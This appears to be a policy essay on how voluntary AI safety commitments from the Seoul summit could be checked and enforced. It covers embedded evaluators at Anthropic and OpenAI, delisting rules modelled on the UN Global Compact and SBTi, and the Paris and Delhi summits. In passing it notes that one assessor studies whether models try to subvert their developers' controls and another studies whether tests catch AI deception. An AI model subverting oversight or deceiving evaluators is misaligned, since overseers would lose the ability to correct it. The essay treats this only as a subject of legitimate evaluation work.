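The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the company chooses and pays its reviewer, which gives a reviewer who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient. One reply is that auditors also have a reputation to protect, and that a company can avoid reviewers who sell it other services. But reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. A common fund, with someone outside the company choosing the reviewer, would address the problem more directly. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but has said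 that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a weaker promise to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

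The new arrangements replace ones that gave companies much more control over what their assessors published. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved whatever its assessors published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as recently as this autumn, Anthropic could veto a METR review of part of its August risk report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

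Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

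A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. More is public about the terms for the other two, partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

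| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
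| What it can't publish | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that only OpenAI uses internally |
| What it can say about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see what the public can't. But it says its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticised the whole programme for the same limit in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages.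 OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced an assessment. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They took no payment and could publish their main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.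 Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. The right to disclose redactions is still valuable, because without it nobody outside would know how much was missing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is closer to a compliance review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. With Claude Opus 4.6, only Anthropic could judge whether the model was below the relevant threshold, but this time an outsider with access to internal data publicly disagreed with the company.

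An earlier disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it shares a building with some of those people, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts against the suspicion that it is too friendly, but doesn't change Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

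### Company policies or summit pledges

The assessments described above examine a company's models, its monitoring or its risk reports. None of them measures the company against the Seoul commitments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry association, writes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims or add independent methods, but its guidance does not cover compliance with regulation. So far, nobody has the separate job of checking whether a company has kept a promise to governments.

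A compliance review would indirectly cover much of paragraphs I to V. But if a company removes a safeguard from its framework before the review, the reviewer will still find full compliance. For example, a reviewer checking Anthropic against version 3.0 of its policy would have had no reason to mention the promise to pause, because that version no longer contained it.

To check the pledge, a reviewer would need to compare the current framework with its earlier versions and with the Seoul text. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to allowing for this. It proposes that auditors verify developers' claims and evaluate the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, against "relevant standards". Governments could declare the Seoul commitments one of those standards.

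Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is probably right about claims that a model is safe. But an assessor who already works inside a company could answer simpler questions in a page: does the framework still contain conditions for halting development and deployment, did the company apply them to every model it trained this year, and what has it changed since the last review? Anthropic and OpenAI could add that page to their assessors' terms without anyone's permission. It would also help them keep their promise in paragraph VIII to explain what part outsiders play.

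Review by peers or outside assessors would do nothing about the signatories with the worst record. The four companies that took part in METR's exercise this spring had all published frameworks. A compliance review of Mistral or Z.ai couldn't start, because neither has published a framework to check.

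## Removing firms from the list, and other consequences

Anyone can see that Mistral's and Z.ai's frameworks are missing, so governments could attach a consequence to that without needing a reviewer. The obvious one is delisting, which means removing a signatory from the official list because it has not kept the pledge.

Delisting is also the least developed of the remedies. Nobody appears to have published a plan for AI pledges that covers the grounds for removal, who would decide and how a company could return. No company seems to have been delisted either. The log on the UK government's page records the companies that joined in February 2025 but no removals. Britain has no known procedure for removing a company, but some voluntary schemes in other fields have one, and the UN Global Compact has used its removal rule for almost nineteen years.

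### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join promise to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report every year on what they have done. Like the Seoul commitments, the Compact is voluntary and has no inspectors. It is far larger, however, with more than 20,000 business participants according to its *Non-business application handbook*.

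The removal rule in the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) is easy to adapt because it depends almost entirely on dates. The right-hand column shows how it might work for the Seoul commitments if reports were due at the end of March, before the Geneva summit.

| Step | Global Compact | Possible Seoul version |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | No annual report | No safety framework, or no annual report on it |
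| Finding | The office checks whether a complete report arrived by 31 July | The compiler of the stocktake checks whether the documents arrived by 31 March |
| Notice | The company's public profile changes to "non-communicating" | The official page shows "overdue" beside the name, and the compiler writes to the chief executive |
| Time to correct | Five months, to 31 December | Nine months, to 31 December |
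| Decision | Automatic on 1 January | Automatic on 1 January, unless the company proves that it filed |
| Publication | Name and reason on the website; the company may no longer use the logo | Name, date and reason in a separate list on the same page |
| Return | A new report and a letter from the chief executive explaining the failure and the remedy | The missing document and a similar letter |

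A company that joins the Compact must submit its first report the following year. A similar rule for AI summit pledges would have settled what the four companies that joined three days before the Paris summit had to produce, and when.

The most useful feature of automatic removal after a deadline is that no official has to decide to expel a firm. If British civil servants had to choose whether to remove Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute, the French or Emirati government would probably object before they decided. Telling an annoyed ally that the deadline has passed is easier than defending a decision to expel its firm.

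The Compact has removed many participants under this rule. It first did so in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire. It removed another 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. The removals in the second half of 2014 were about 10% of the participants that had a report due, and almost twice as many companies joined in that period. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* now gives a total of 20,587, though this includes withdrawals and mergers. One of them is the city government of Seoul, which was removed for "failure to communicate progress", according to its UN Global Compact profile.

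Most of these removals did the Compact little harm. *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), an analysis of 15,853 companies, found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones. The Seoul list has only twenty firms, so a host would notice the loss of any of them.

Removal can hardly hurt a member's reputation if nobody hears about it. In late 2016 the UN Global Compact dropped more than 2,300 charities, associations and other non-business members, almost 43% of the total, without mentioning it on its news pages. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, agreed with the removals but thought the Compact was wrong to keep quiet about them.

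### Silence and conduct

A company loses its place in the UN Global Compact mainly for failing to report, and what it reports matters much less. The Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the initiative has neither "the mandate or resources" to monitor performance. If someone accuses a participant of serious abuses, the office asks the company to respond within two months, and a company that keeps refusing can eventually lose its place. The office removes a company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, and only if the company admits to it or a court or similar body finds it guilty.

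The UN's own inspectors criticised this weak monitoring in 2011, as Common Dreams (2011) reported. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, looked for its effects in the records of about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using several statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members did worse than non-members on the human rights and environmental measures that were expensive to improve, and better only on superficial ones. The reporting rule was laxer then. A new member could go four years without a report before the Compact removed it, until a change in 2009 cut this to two. A stricter deadline might have produced more reports, but there is little reason to think it would have improved how members treated people or the environment.

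Berliner and Prakash also describe Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, which did little for the environment in its early years, when nobody outside checked its members. It introduced outside monitoring in 2005, and later research found that members then began to pollute less than non-members.

A Seoul rule copied from the Compact would have the same gap. Mistral could stay on the list by publishing two vague pages. The rule also wouldn't penalize Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic has a framework and reports on it in detail. Even the Compact's last resort wouldn't apply, because Anthropic announced the change openly but didn't admit to a breach, and no court is responsible for determining whether there was one.

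### When a company would keep the pledge

Invented figures help show when the threat of removal would change what a company does. Suppose a company loses 5 units by keeping the pledge and gains 4 in goodwill from being on the list. If removed, it would lose 8 through embarrassment and lost business. If it breaks the pledge, the probability of detection is 0.9.

If the company stays out, it gets 0. If it joins and keeps the pledge, it gets 4 − 5 = −1. If it joins and breaks the pledge, its result depends on how often the host acts on the breaches that come to light. Suppose the host removes half of the companies it catches. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6, which leaves the company with 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so it joins and breaks the pledge.

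| Worth of a place on the list | Share of detected breaches punished | Expected penalty | Join and keep | Join and break | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half | 3.6 | −1 | 0.4 | Joins and breaks the pledge |
| 4 | All | 7.2 | −1 | −3.2 | Stays out |
| 7 | Half | 3.6 | 2 | 3.4 | Joins and breaks the pledge |
| 7 | All | 7.2 | 2 | −0.2 | Joins and keeps the pledge |

So the company keeps the pledge only if the value of its place on the list and the expected penalty each exceed the 5 it costs to comply. With these figures, the host would have to remove at least 70% of the companies it catches breaking the pledge. An automatic rule could achieve that, but a host that makes exceptions for companies it favors might not.

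Harsher penalties don't help when a place on the list is worth only 4 to the company. A penalty of 80 would just make the company more determined to stay out. That isn't always bad, since the public would no longer mistake an empty promise for a safeguard, but the company wouldn't be any safer. Delisting gets companies to comply only where membership is worth more to them than compliance costs.

A detection probability of 0.9 is reasonable for a missing framework, which anyone can look for, but much too high for a promise about what a company does with a model it hasn't released. At 0.3, the expected penalty is only 2.4 even if the host punishes every breach it finds, so the company would break the pledge even with a place worth 7. Assessors inside the company could raise the probability of detection.

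Companies already on the list have received most of the goodwill from joining, so the penalty matters more for them. They could also resign just before the deadline to avoid it. The Compact lets participants withdraw whenever they like, but it still records them as delisted, with withdrawal as the reason. A Seoul rule would need to do the same.

Nobody knows how much a place on the Seoul list benefits a firm. It brings no contracts or legal privileges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have complied anyway, since they already had frameworks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the pledge, suggests that people notice whether a company has a safety plan but pay almost no attention to what the plan contains. If that's right, removing a firm for having no framework might slightly hurt its reputation, but most people wouldn't understand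 why a firm was removed for having a bad one.

### Two Seoul signatories that lost a listing

Microsoft and Amazon have already had climate pledges delisted. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UN-backed body that checks companies' climate targets, gives a company 24 months to submit a target after it commits to setting one. Of 590 companies with net-zero pledges, 239 missed the deadline, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*. In March 2024 SBTi revealed that it had removed the commitments of those 239, including Microsoft, Walmart and Unilever. Amazon had lost its net-zero listing the year before.

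The Science Based Targets initiative's (SBTi) removal of 239 companies' net-zero commitments is probably the closest parallel to the Seoul case, since companies had promised to produce a document by a date and many didn't. The outcome is not encouraging. By July 2025 only 17 of the 239 had a net-zero target approved by SBTi, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025), although others may have been waiting for a decision. Microsoft, which still had a shorter-term target approved by SBTi, said in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its goals.

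Removal is supposed to work mainly as a threat, so it also matters how many companies met the deadline. About 59% of the 590 did, while twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 60%, published a framework without any threat of removal. The comparison is weak evidence because the promises were so different. A net-zero plan can commit a company to decades of spending, and many of the companies pledged before SBTi had written the standard they would have to meet. Still, the figures provide no evidence that the threat of removal makes a large difference.

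Several of the removed companies also belonged to the Climate Pledge, a looser scheme that Amazon co-founded, with no cap on the use of carbon offsets. An AI company that lost its place on the Seoul list could likewise point to a newer and vaguer declaration, such as the Paris Call, which Mistral has already endorsed.

### Help or penalties

Scholars of international law and politics have debated since the 1990s whether penalties are the right response to broken promises. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They don't sign treaties that go against their interests, their officials feel obliged to obey the law, and following an existing rule takes less effort than reconsidering whether to follow it every time. When they do fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes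 it requires take time. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and preferred to clarify the rule, help governments that are struggling to comply and keep everyone talking.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was generally good but doubted the usual explanation. Governments may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. The paper imagines a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She finds as few mistakes at their concerts as in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

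The paper calls a treaty "deep" if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In its example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating, but the other can retaliate by temporarily raising its own tariffs. A cut of 5% holds if the other country threatens to retaliate for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

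Trade is the best real example that Downs and colleagues give. Under GATT, the trade agreement that began in the 1940s, governments used formal sanctions only once. When they agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, whose procedure authorises retaliation almost automatically. Downs and colleagues admit that the dispute is hard to settle, partly because nobody can observe the treaties that governments avoided, and that some late Cold War arms agreements made deep cuts with little enforcement.

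Both sides were writing about governments and treaties, so neither theory fully fits companies and voluntary pledges. The Chayeses' argument is weaker here because it rests partly on a duty to obey the law, and the Seoul commitments aren't law. But ambiguity does explain much of the dispute over paragraph IV, and it gives companies that deny building frontier AI an argument. Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse. A small company may have nobody to write a framework, but Cohere and Naver each wrote one, and there are now a dozen examples to copy from. Lack of time is an even weaker excuse, since the deadline passed almost two years ago.

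Some evidence also supports dialogue. Thrall (2021) found that membership of the Global Compact makes companies significantly more likely to respond publicly when campaigners accuse them of human rights violations. This is useful, though responding to an accusation is easier than fixing the problem.

Downs and his co-authors better explain what happened to the promise to pause. The promise to publish a framework was shallow for companies that already had one, and they kept it without any threat. A promise to pause while competitors go ahead is about as deep as a promise can be, and Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping it. According to Downs and his co-authors, a penalty has to hurt the company at least as much as the breach benefits it. A developer that expects to lose the lead in AI by pausing won't be deterred by being removed from a government web page.

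So delisting suits promises that are easy to keep, and for those the two approaches work quite well together. The months between notice and removal are a good time for a host to offer help. It could settle whether the company's models count as frontier AI, send the company a template and put it in touch with someone who has written a framework. If the company still publishes nothing by December, it has no excuse left that the Chayeses would accept.

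### Marking the name instead

A milder option is to leave the company on the list and write "not met" beside its name. SBTi made a similar change in January 2023, when it began marking companies that missed the deadline "Commitment Removed" in its public table instead of deleting them, according to its *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023). It gave companies that had committed under the old policy six months to catch up.

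A mark has two advantages over removal. A marked company is still bound by its pledge, whereas a removed company can say that the pledge no longer applies to it. Marking also keeps companies on the list. If Britain kept only the twelve companies whose frameworks METR lists, nine would be American and none would be French or Chinese. MLex (2025) reported the February 2025 additions as a significant increase in Chinese participation, and removal would undo all of that increase.

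Investors may respond to an official mark against a company. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* reports that shares in companies labelled "non-communicating" lost an average of 1.6% over five trading days, relative to what would be expected without the label. But Engelen (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations*, found no effect on share prices from accusations of human rights violations, which most people would consider worse than a late report. Perhaps investors trust an official list more than a disputed accusation, or perhaps one of the results is a fluke. A fall in share price could not penalize the Technology Innovation Institute, which is a state body and has no shares.

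Watchdogs such as the Midas Project already publish their own marks. Companies would find it harder to dismiss an official mark as a campaigner's opinion, and Britain could add one by editing a page it already runs.

### Seats at the summit

Hosts could also refuse to invite companies that have broken an earlier pledge. They already choose who attends each part of a summit. The hosts in Seoul invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley Park, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. But nobody seems to have proposed using invitations to enforce the pledges.

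Excluding firms from summits would be quick and visible, and chief executives seem to like attending. But it would remove the people a stocktake is supposed to question. It also depends on whether the host is willing to exclude a particular firm. France would hardly have shut Mistral out of a summit in Paris, and the Emirates won't turn away an institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

A narrower rule would bar a company from joining a new pledge until it has accounted for the old one. The company could still attend and answer questions, but it would miss the announcement and the photograph. Under that rule, Mistral would have had to publish its framework, or explain in writing why it had none, before it endorsed the Paris Call. The host would give up little by enforcing this rule, except when the company is its own national champion.

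### Procurement conditions

The strongest consequence short of fines and other legal penalties would be for governments to buy AI systems only from companies that have kept their summit pledges. The UN Global Compact has a rule that works in the opposite direction, under which a company can lose its membership if the UN suspends it from its list of approved suppliers, according to the Compact's *Non-business application handbook*.

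Only this option would clearly raise the value of a place on the list, from 4 towards 7 in the invented example. Much more would also depend on the finding. A company that loses a large contract will challenge the decision, and it would be easy to defend a finding that the company published no framework but difficult to defend one that it did not adequately assess its risks. The condition should therefore cover only promises that anyone can check, at least until independent reviewers can vouch for the rest.

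A rule against buying from firms that break their pledges would work unevenly. A ministry that depends on one supplier can't credibly threaten to drop it, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would lose little in countries that wouldn't buy from it anyway. France would have the most influence over Mistral but would probably be the most reluctant to use it.

Buyers could start by asking on the tender form whether the bidder has agreed to any AI summit pledge and where to find the document it promised to publish. A bidder that had not published the document would have to say so to a customer whose contract it wants. One government could add the question to its own forms without waiting for the other signatories' governments to agree.

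## Why Paris and Delhi adopted none of these mechanisms

One government can add a question to its own tender forms, but most of the other remedies need a summit's agreement. The Paris summit opened on the day the Seoul commitments fell due, so it was the obvious place to check whether signatories had kept them. Neither the Paris summit nor the Delhi summit a year later adopted a stocktake, a reporting duty, a review or a penalty.

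The texts adopted in Paris and Delhi include none of these mechanisms. It is harder to find out whether any government argued for one and lost, because the negotiations were private and only late drafts have become public.

### What people asked of Paris

Before the Paris summit, the consultation platform Make.org, the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society and three French institutions consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, in partnership with the French presidency. The consultation ran from September to December 2024, and the results were presented in Paris on 9 December. According to Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, the proposals included an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" and clear thresholds for oversight. The consultation's organisers also hoped the summit would begin a recurring process like the UN climate conferences.

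A report card on company commitments would be close to a stocktake. The published summary doesn't specify who would fill it in or which commitments it would cover, but the French government knew of the idea two months before the summit. Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action".

More detailed advice came late. GovAI and the Oxford authors published their proposals in January 2025, when governments were already discussing drafts of the summit statement. The Future of Life Institute sent interim recommendations in November and final ones on 6 February. The institute wanted France to have the Seoul signatories submit their frameworks well before the summit and publish them for scrutiny. It also wanted France to name the next hosts early, so that they could learn from their predecessors, and to persuade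 the leading companies to accept independent verification.

By then the wording was settled. The European Commission had presented drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent them the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission revised its text after comments from the member states, but those comments aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any member state asked for a review of the Seoul commitments.

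### What Paris adopted

Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft of the Paris summit statement, dated 30 January, the week before the summit. In the draft, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and add that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has the same sentence and contains nothing about whether the companies had kept those commitments.

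At the end of the statement, the governments say they look forward to four other events "to follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. None of these events had a mandate to check the Seoul commitments. India's summit isn't on the list, perhaps because India announced it only as the Paris meeting closed.

Governments had also let one of their own promises lapse. In Seoul they agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Transformer pointed out that the leaked draft didn't mention these thresholds or include a plan for developing them, and neither does the final text. An OECD project on risk thresholds was under way, and the Future of Life Institute asked France to feed it into the EU's code of practice.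 But an honest stocktake in Paris would have covered unfinished government work as well as missing company documents. That may have made a stocktake less attractive to the people drafting the statement, though there is no evidence that anyone raised the point.

Some companies presented their safety frameworks in Paris, but outside the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations hastily arranged these sessions in hotels around the city. The companies were available to answer questions, but ministers were not required to attend.

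### What people asked of Delhi

The clearest request for a review came ten months before the Delhi summit, in *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a survey of 44 civil society organisations, conducted just after the Paris summit. Each organisation ranked ten proposals, with ten points for its first choice, nine for its second and so on.

Legal bans on the most dangerous AI systems ranked first, with an average score of 7.25. Mandatory independent audits ranked second, with 6.52. That option also included "rigorous verification of AI safety commitments with follow-up and penalties for noncompliance", so it's unclear from the score how many organisations wanted penalties and how many mainly wanted audits. The sample was also small and self-selected. But India received a specific recommendation to set up mechanisms to verify that earlier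 safety commitments "have been fulfilled", and to report publicly on progress and gaps.

The same organisations ranked regular high-level summits last, with a score of 3.16. Many of the people who most wanted enforcement evidently didn't think summits were the best place to get it.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the main advocates, had also stopped asking for such mechanisms. *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) includes the Seoul commitments in a timeline but doesn't request a review of them. The institute asked for more frequent summits and for "commensurate safety guarantees" from developers, and suggested that emerging economies use their combined market power to demand safety documents from foreign companies. It published these recommendations on 15 February, the day before the summit opened and five days after the declaration had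 reached nearly its final form.

### The Delhi declaration

Governments committed to even less in Delhi than in Paris. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared library of successful uses. On risk, they recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text doesn't mention any earlier summit or the Seoul commitments, which the Paris text had noted.

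The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a late draft dated 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word. But it is marked "revised", and there are signs that governments had already weakened some of the text. Bertuzzi's *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* (2026) reports that Brussels was at first uneasy about commitments implied in the draft. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons" and left out the word "inclusivity", a theme of the Indian prime minister's speech.

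None of these reports mentions a provision on the Seoul commitments. The implied commitments that worried the EU could have been about follow-up, but Bertuzzi links its concerns to new Indian-led bodies that would duplicate the UN's. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) concludes that the Delhi summit created no enforcement arrangements.

### A second set of company pledges

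On 19 February, India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen companies signed them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultures. They have "flexibility" in the choice of tools and evaluation methods for this testing, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

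Anyone could check the first promise by looking at whether a company has published findings on usage. But the accounts published at the time include no deadline, so a company that has published nothing isn't late. This makes the Delhi pledges weaker than the Seoul commitments, which had one deadline. The accounts also include no common format for the findings and nobody to compare them.

The pledges made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were absent from the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

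All seven foreign companies on The Asia Group's list of eleven are Seoul signatories that had published a framework. Mistral isn't on the list, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote in Delhi about the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, so the hosts could have asked him about Mistral's missing framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke there, and five days later the company dropped its promise to pause.

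### Rejected, diluted or never proposed

| Remedy | Closest public request to Paris | Closest public request to Delhi | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines and wording | Thresholds for oversight, from the consultation | Working groups to define risk thresholds | Absent from the public drafts; earlier drafts unknown |
| Stocktake | Report card on company commitments | Verification of earlier pledges, with public reports | Absent from the public drafts; earlier drafts unknown |
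| Reporting to safety institutes | Standards for institutes to audit companies | None about the Seoul commitments | Absent from the public drafts; earlier drafts unknown |
| Peer or outside review | Independent verification that companies would accept | Mandatory independent audits | Absent from the public drafts; earlier drafts unknown |
| Delisting | None | Unspecified "penalties for noncompliance" | Probably never reached negotiators |

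There is no public evidence that any government formally proposed one of the five mechanisms at either summit, or that another government rejected one. The renamed commons is the only documented case of dilution that comes close, but it was a library of testing tools rather than a check on companies. Most likely, the ideas stayed in consultations and policy papers, and no delegation put them into a draft. Governments may still have discussed them in meetings with no public record.

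### Three summits compared

Most explanations for the missing mechanisms point to something that changed after the Seoul summit. Seoul is worth including in a comparison because its hosts could have scheduled a review for Paris and didn't. The counts of "AI safety" come from Singh and colleagues.

| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' main interest | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Innovation, investment and public-interest AI | Adoption and development |
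| Parties to the declaration | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| References to "AI safety" | 14 | 6 | None |
| Permanent secretariat | No | No | No |
| Mechanism to check company pledges | No | No | No |

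The Seoul summit produced no mechanism, even though its hosts cared about safety, the American administration supported the process and there were only eleven parties. New hosts, a hostile American administration and wider membership may all have made a mechanism less likely at later summits, but they don't explain why Seoul lacked one. The hosts in Seoul could not have reviewed the companies' promises on the day the companies made them, and may have assumed that France would do so later.

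The lack of a secretariat is the only possible cause in the table that was present at every summit. That makes it a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, because no summit with a secretariat exists for comparison.

### Hosts with other plans

Much of the explanation is that the hosts set the agenda. A member of the Paris steering committee writes in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France chose to move away from the safety focus of the earlier summits and to promote open innovation, sustainability and inclusion. President Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for AI in France. Transformer reports that Bouverot, one of the summit's organisers, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". An organiser with that view has little reason to use summit time to check which signatories have published plans for managing those risks.

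The timing supports this explanation. The draft of 30 January had no mechanism, and the United States and Britain announced only on 11 February that they wouldn't sign, so their refusal didn't remove one at the last minute.

India's priorities were different again. It arranged its summit around people, planet and progress, and assigned safe and trusted AI to one of seven working groups. Indian ministers weren't hostile to rules, and in Paris Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for "governance and standards" to manage risks, according to The Wire. But India had not joined the Seoul Declaration and no Indian company had made the Seoul commitments, so Indian officials could easily have regarded checking whether those commitments were kept as someone else's responsibility.

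National favouritism is also at best a partial explanation. France might have wanted to spare Mistral, but India had no company to protect and behaved in much the same way.

However, a busy agenda is a poor explanation for leaving out one sentence asking the next host to publish a list of frameworks. The Paris statement includes an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs, both of which take up more space than that sentence would have. The request was left out because the hosts didn't want it enough to propose it.

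### Washington

The United States opposed international oversight at both summits. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked burdensome regulation. In Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026).

But the United States then endorsed the Delhi declaration, which had no mechanism either. If American refusal to sign were the whole explanation, the Paris declaration would probably have gone further than Delhi's, because the remaining governments didn't need to please Washington once it had declined. However, they had fixed the Paris text a week earlier, probably in the hope that the United States would sign.

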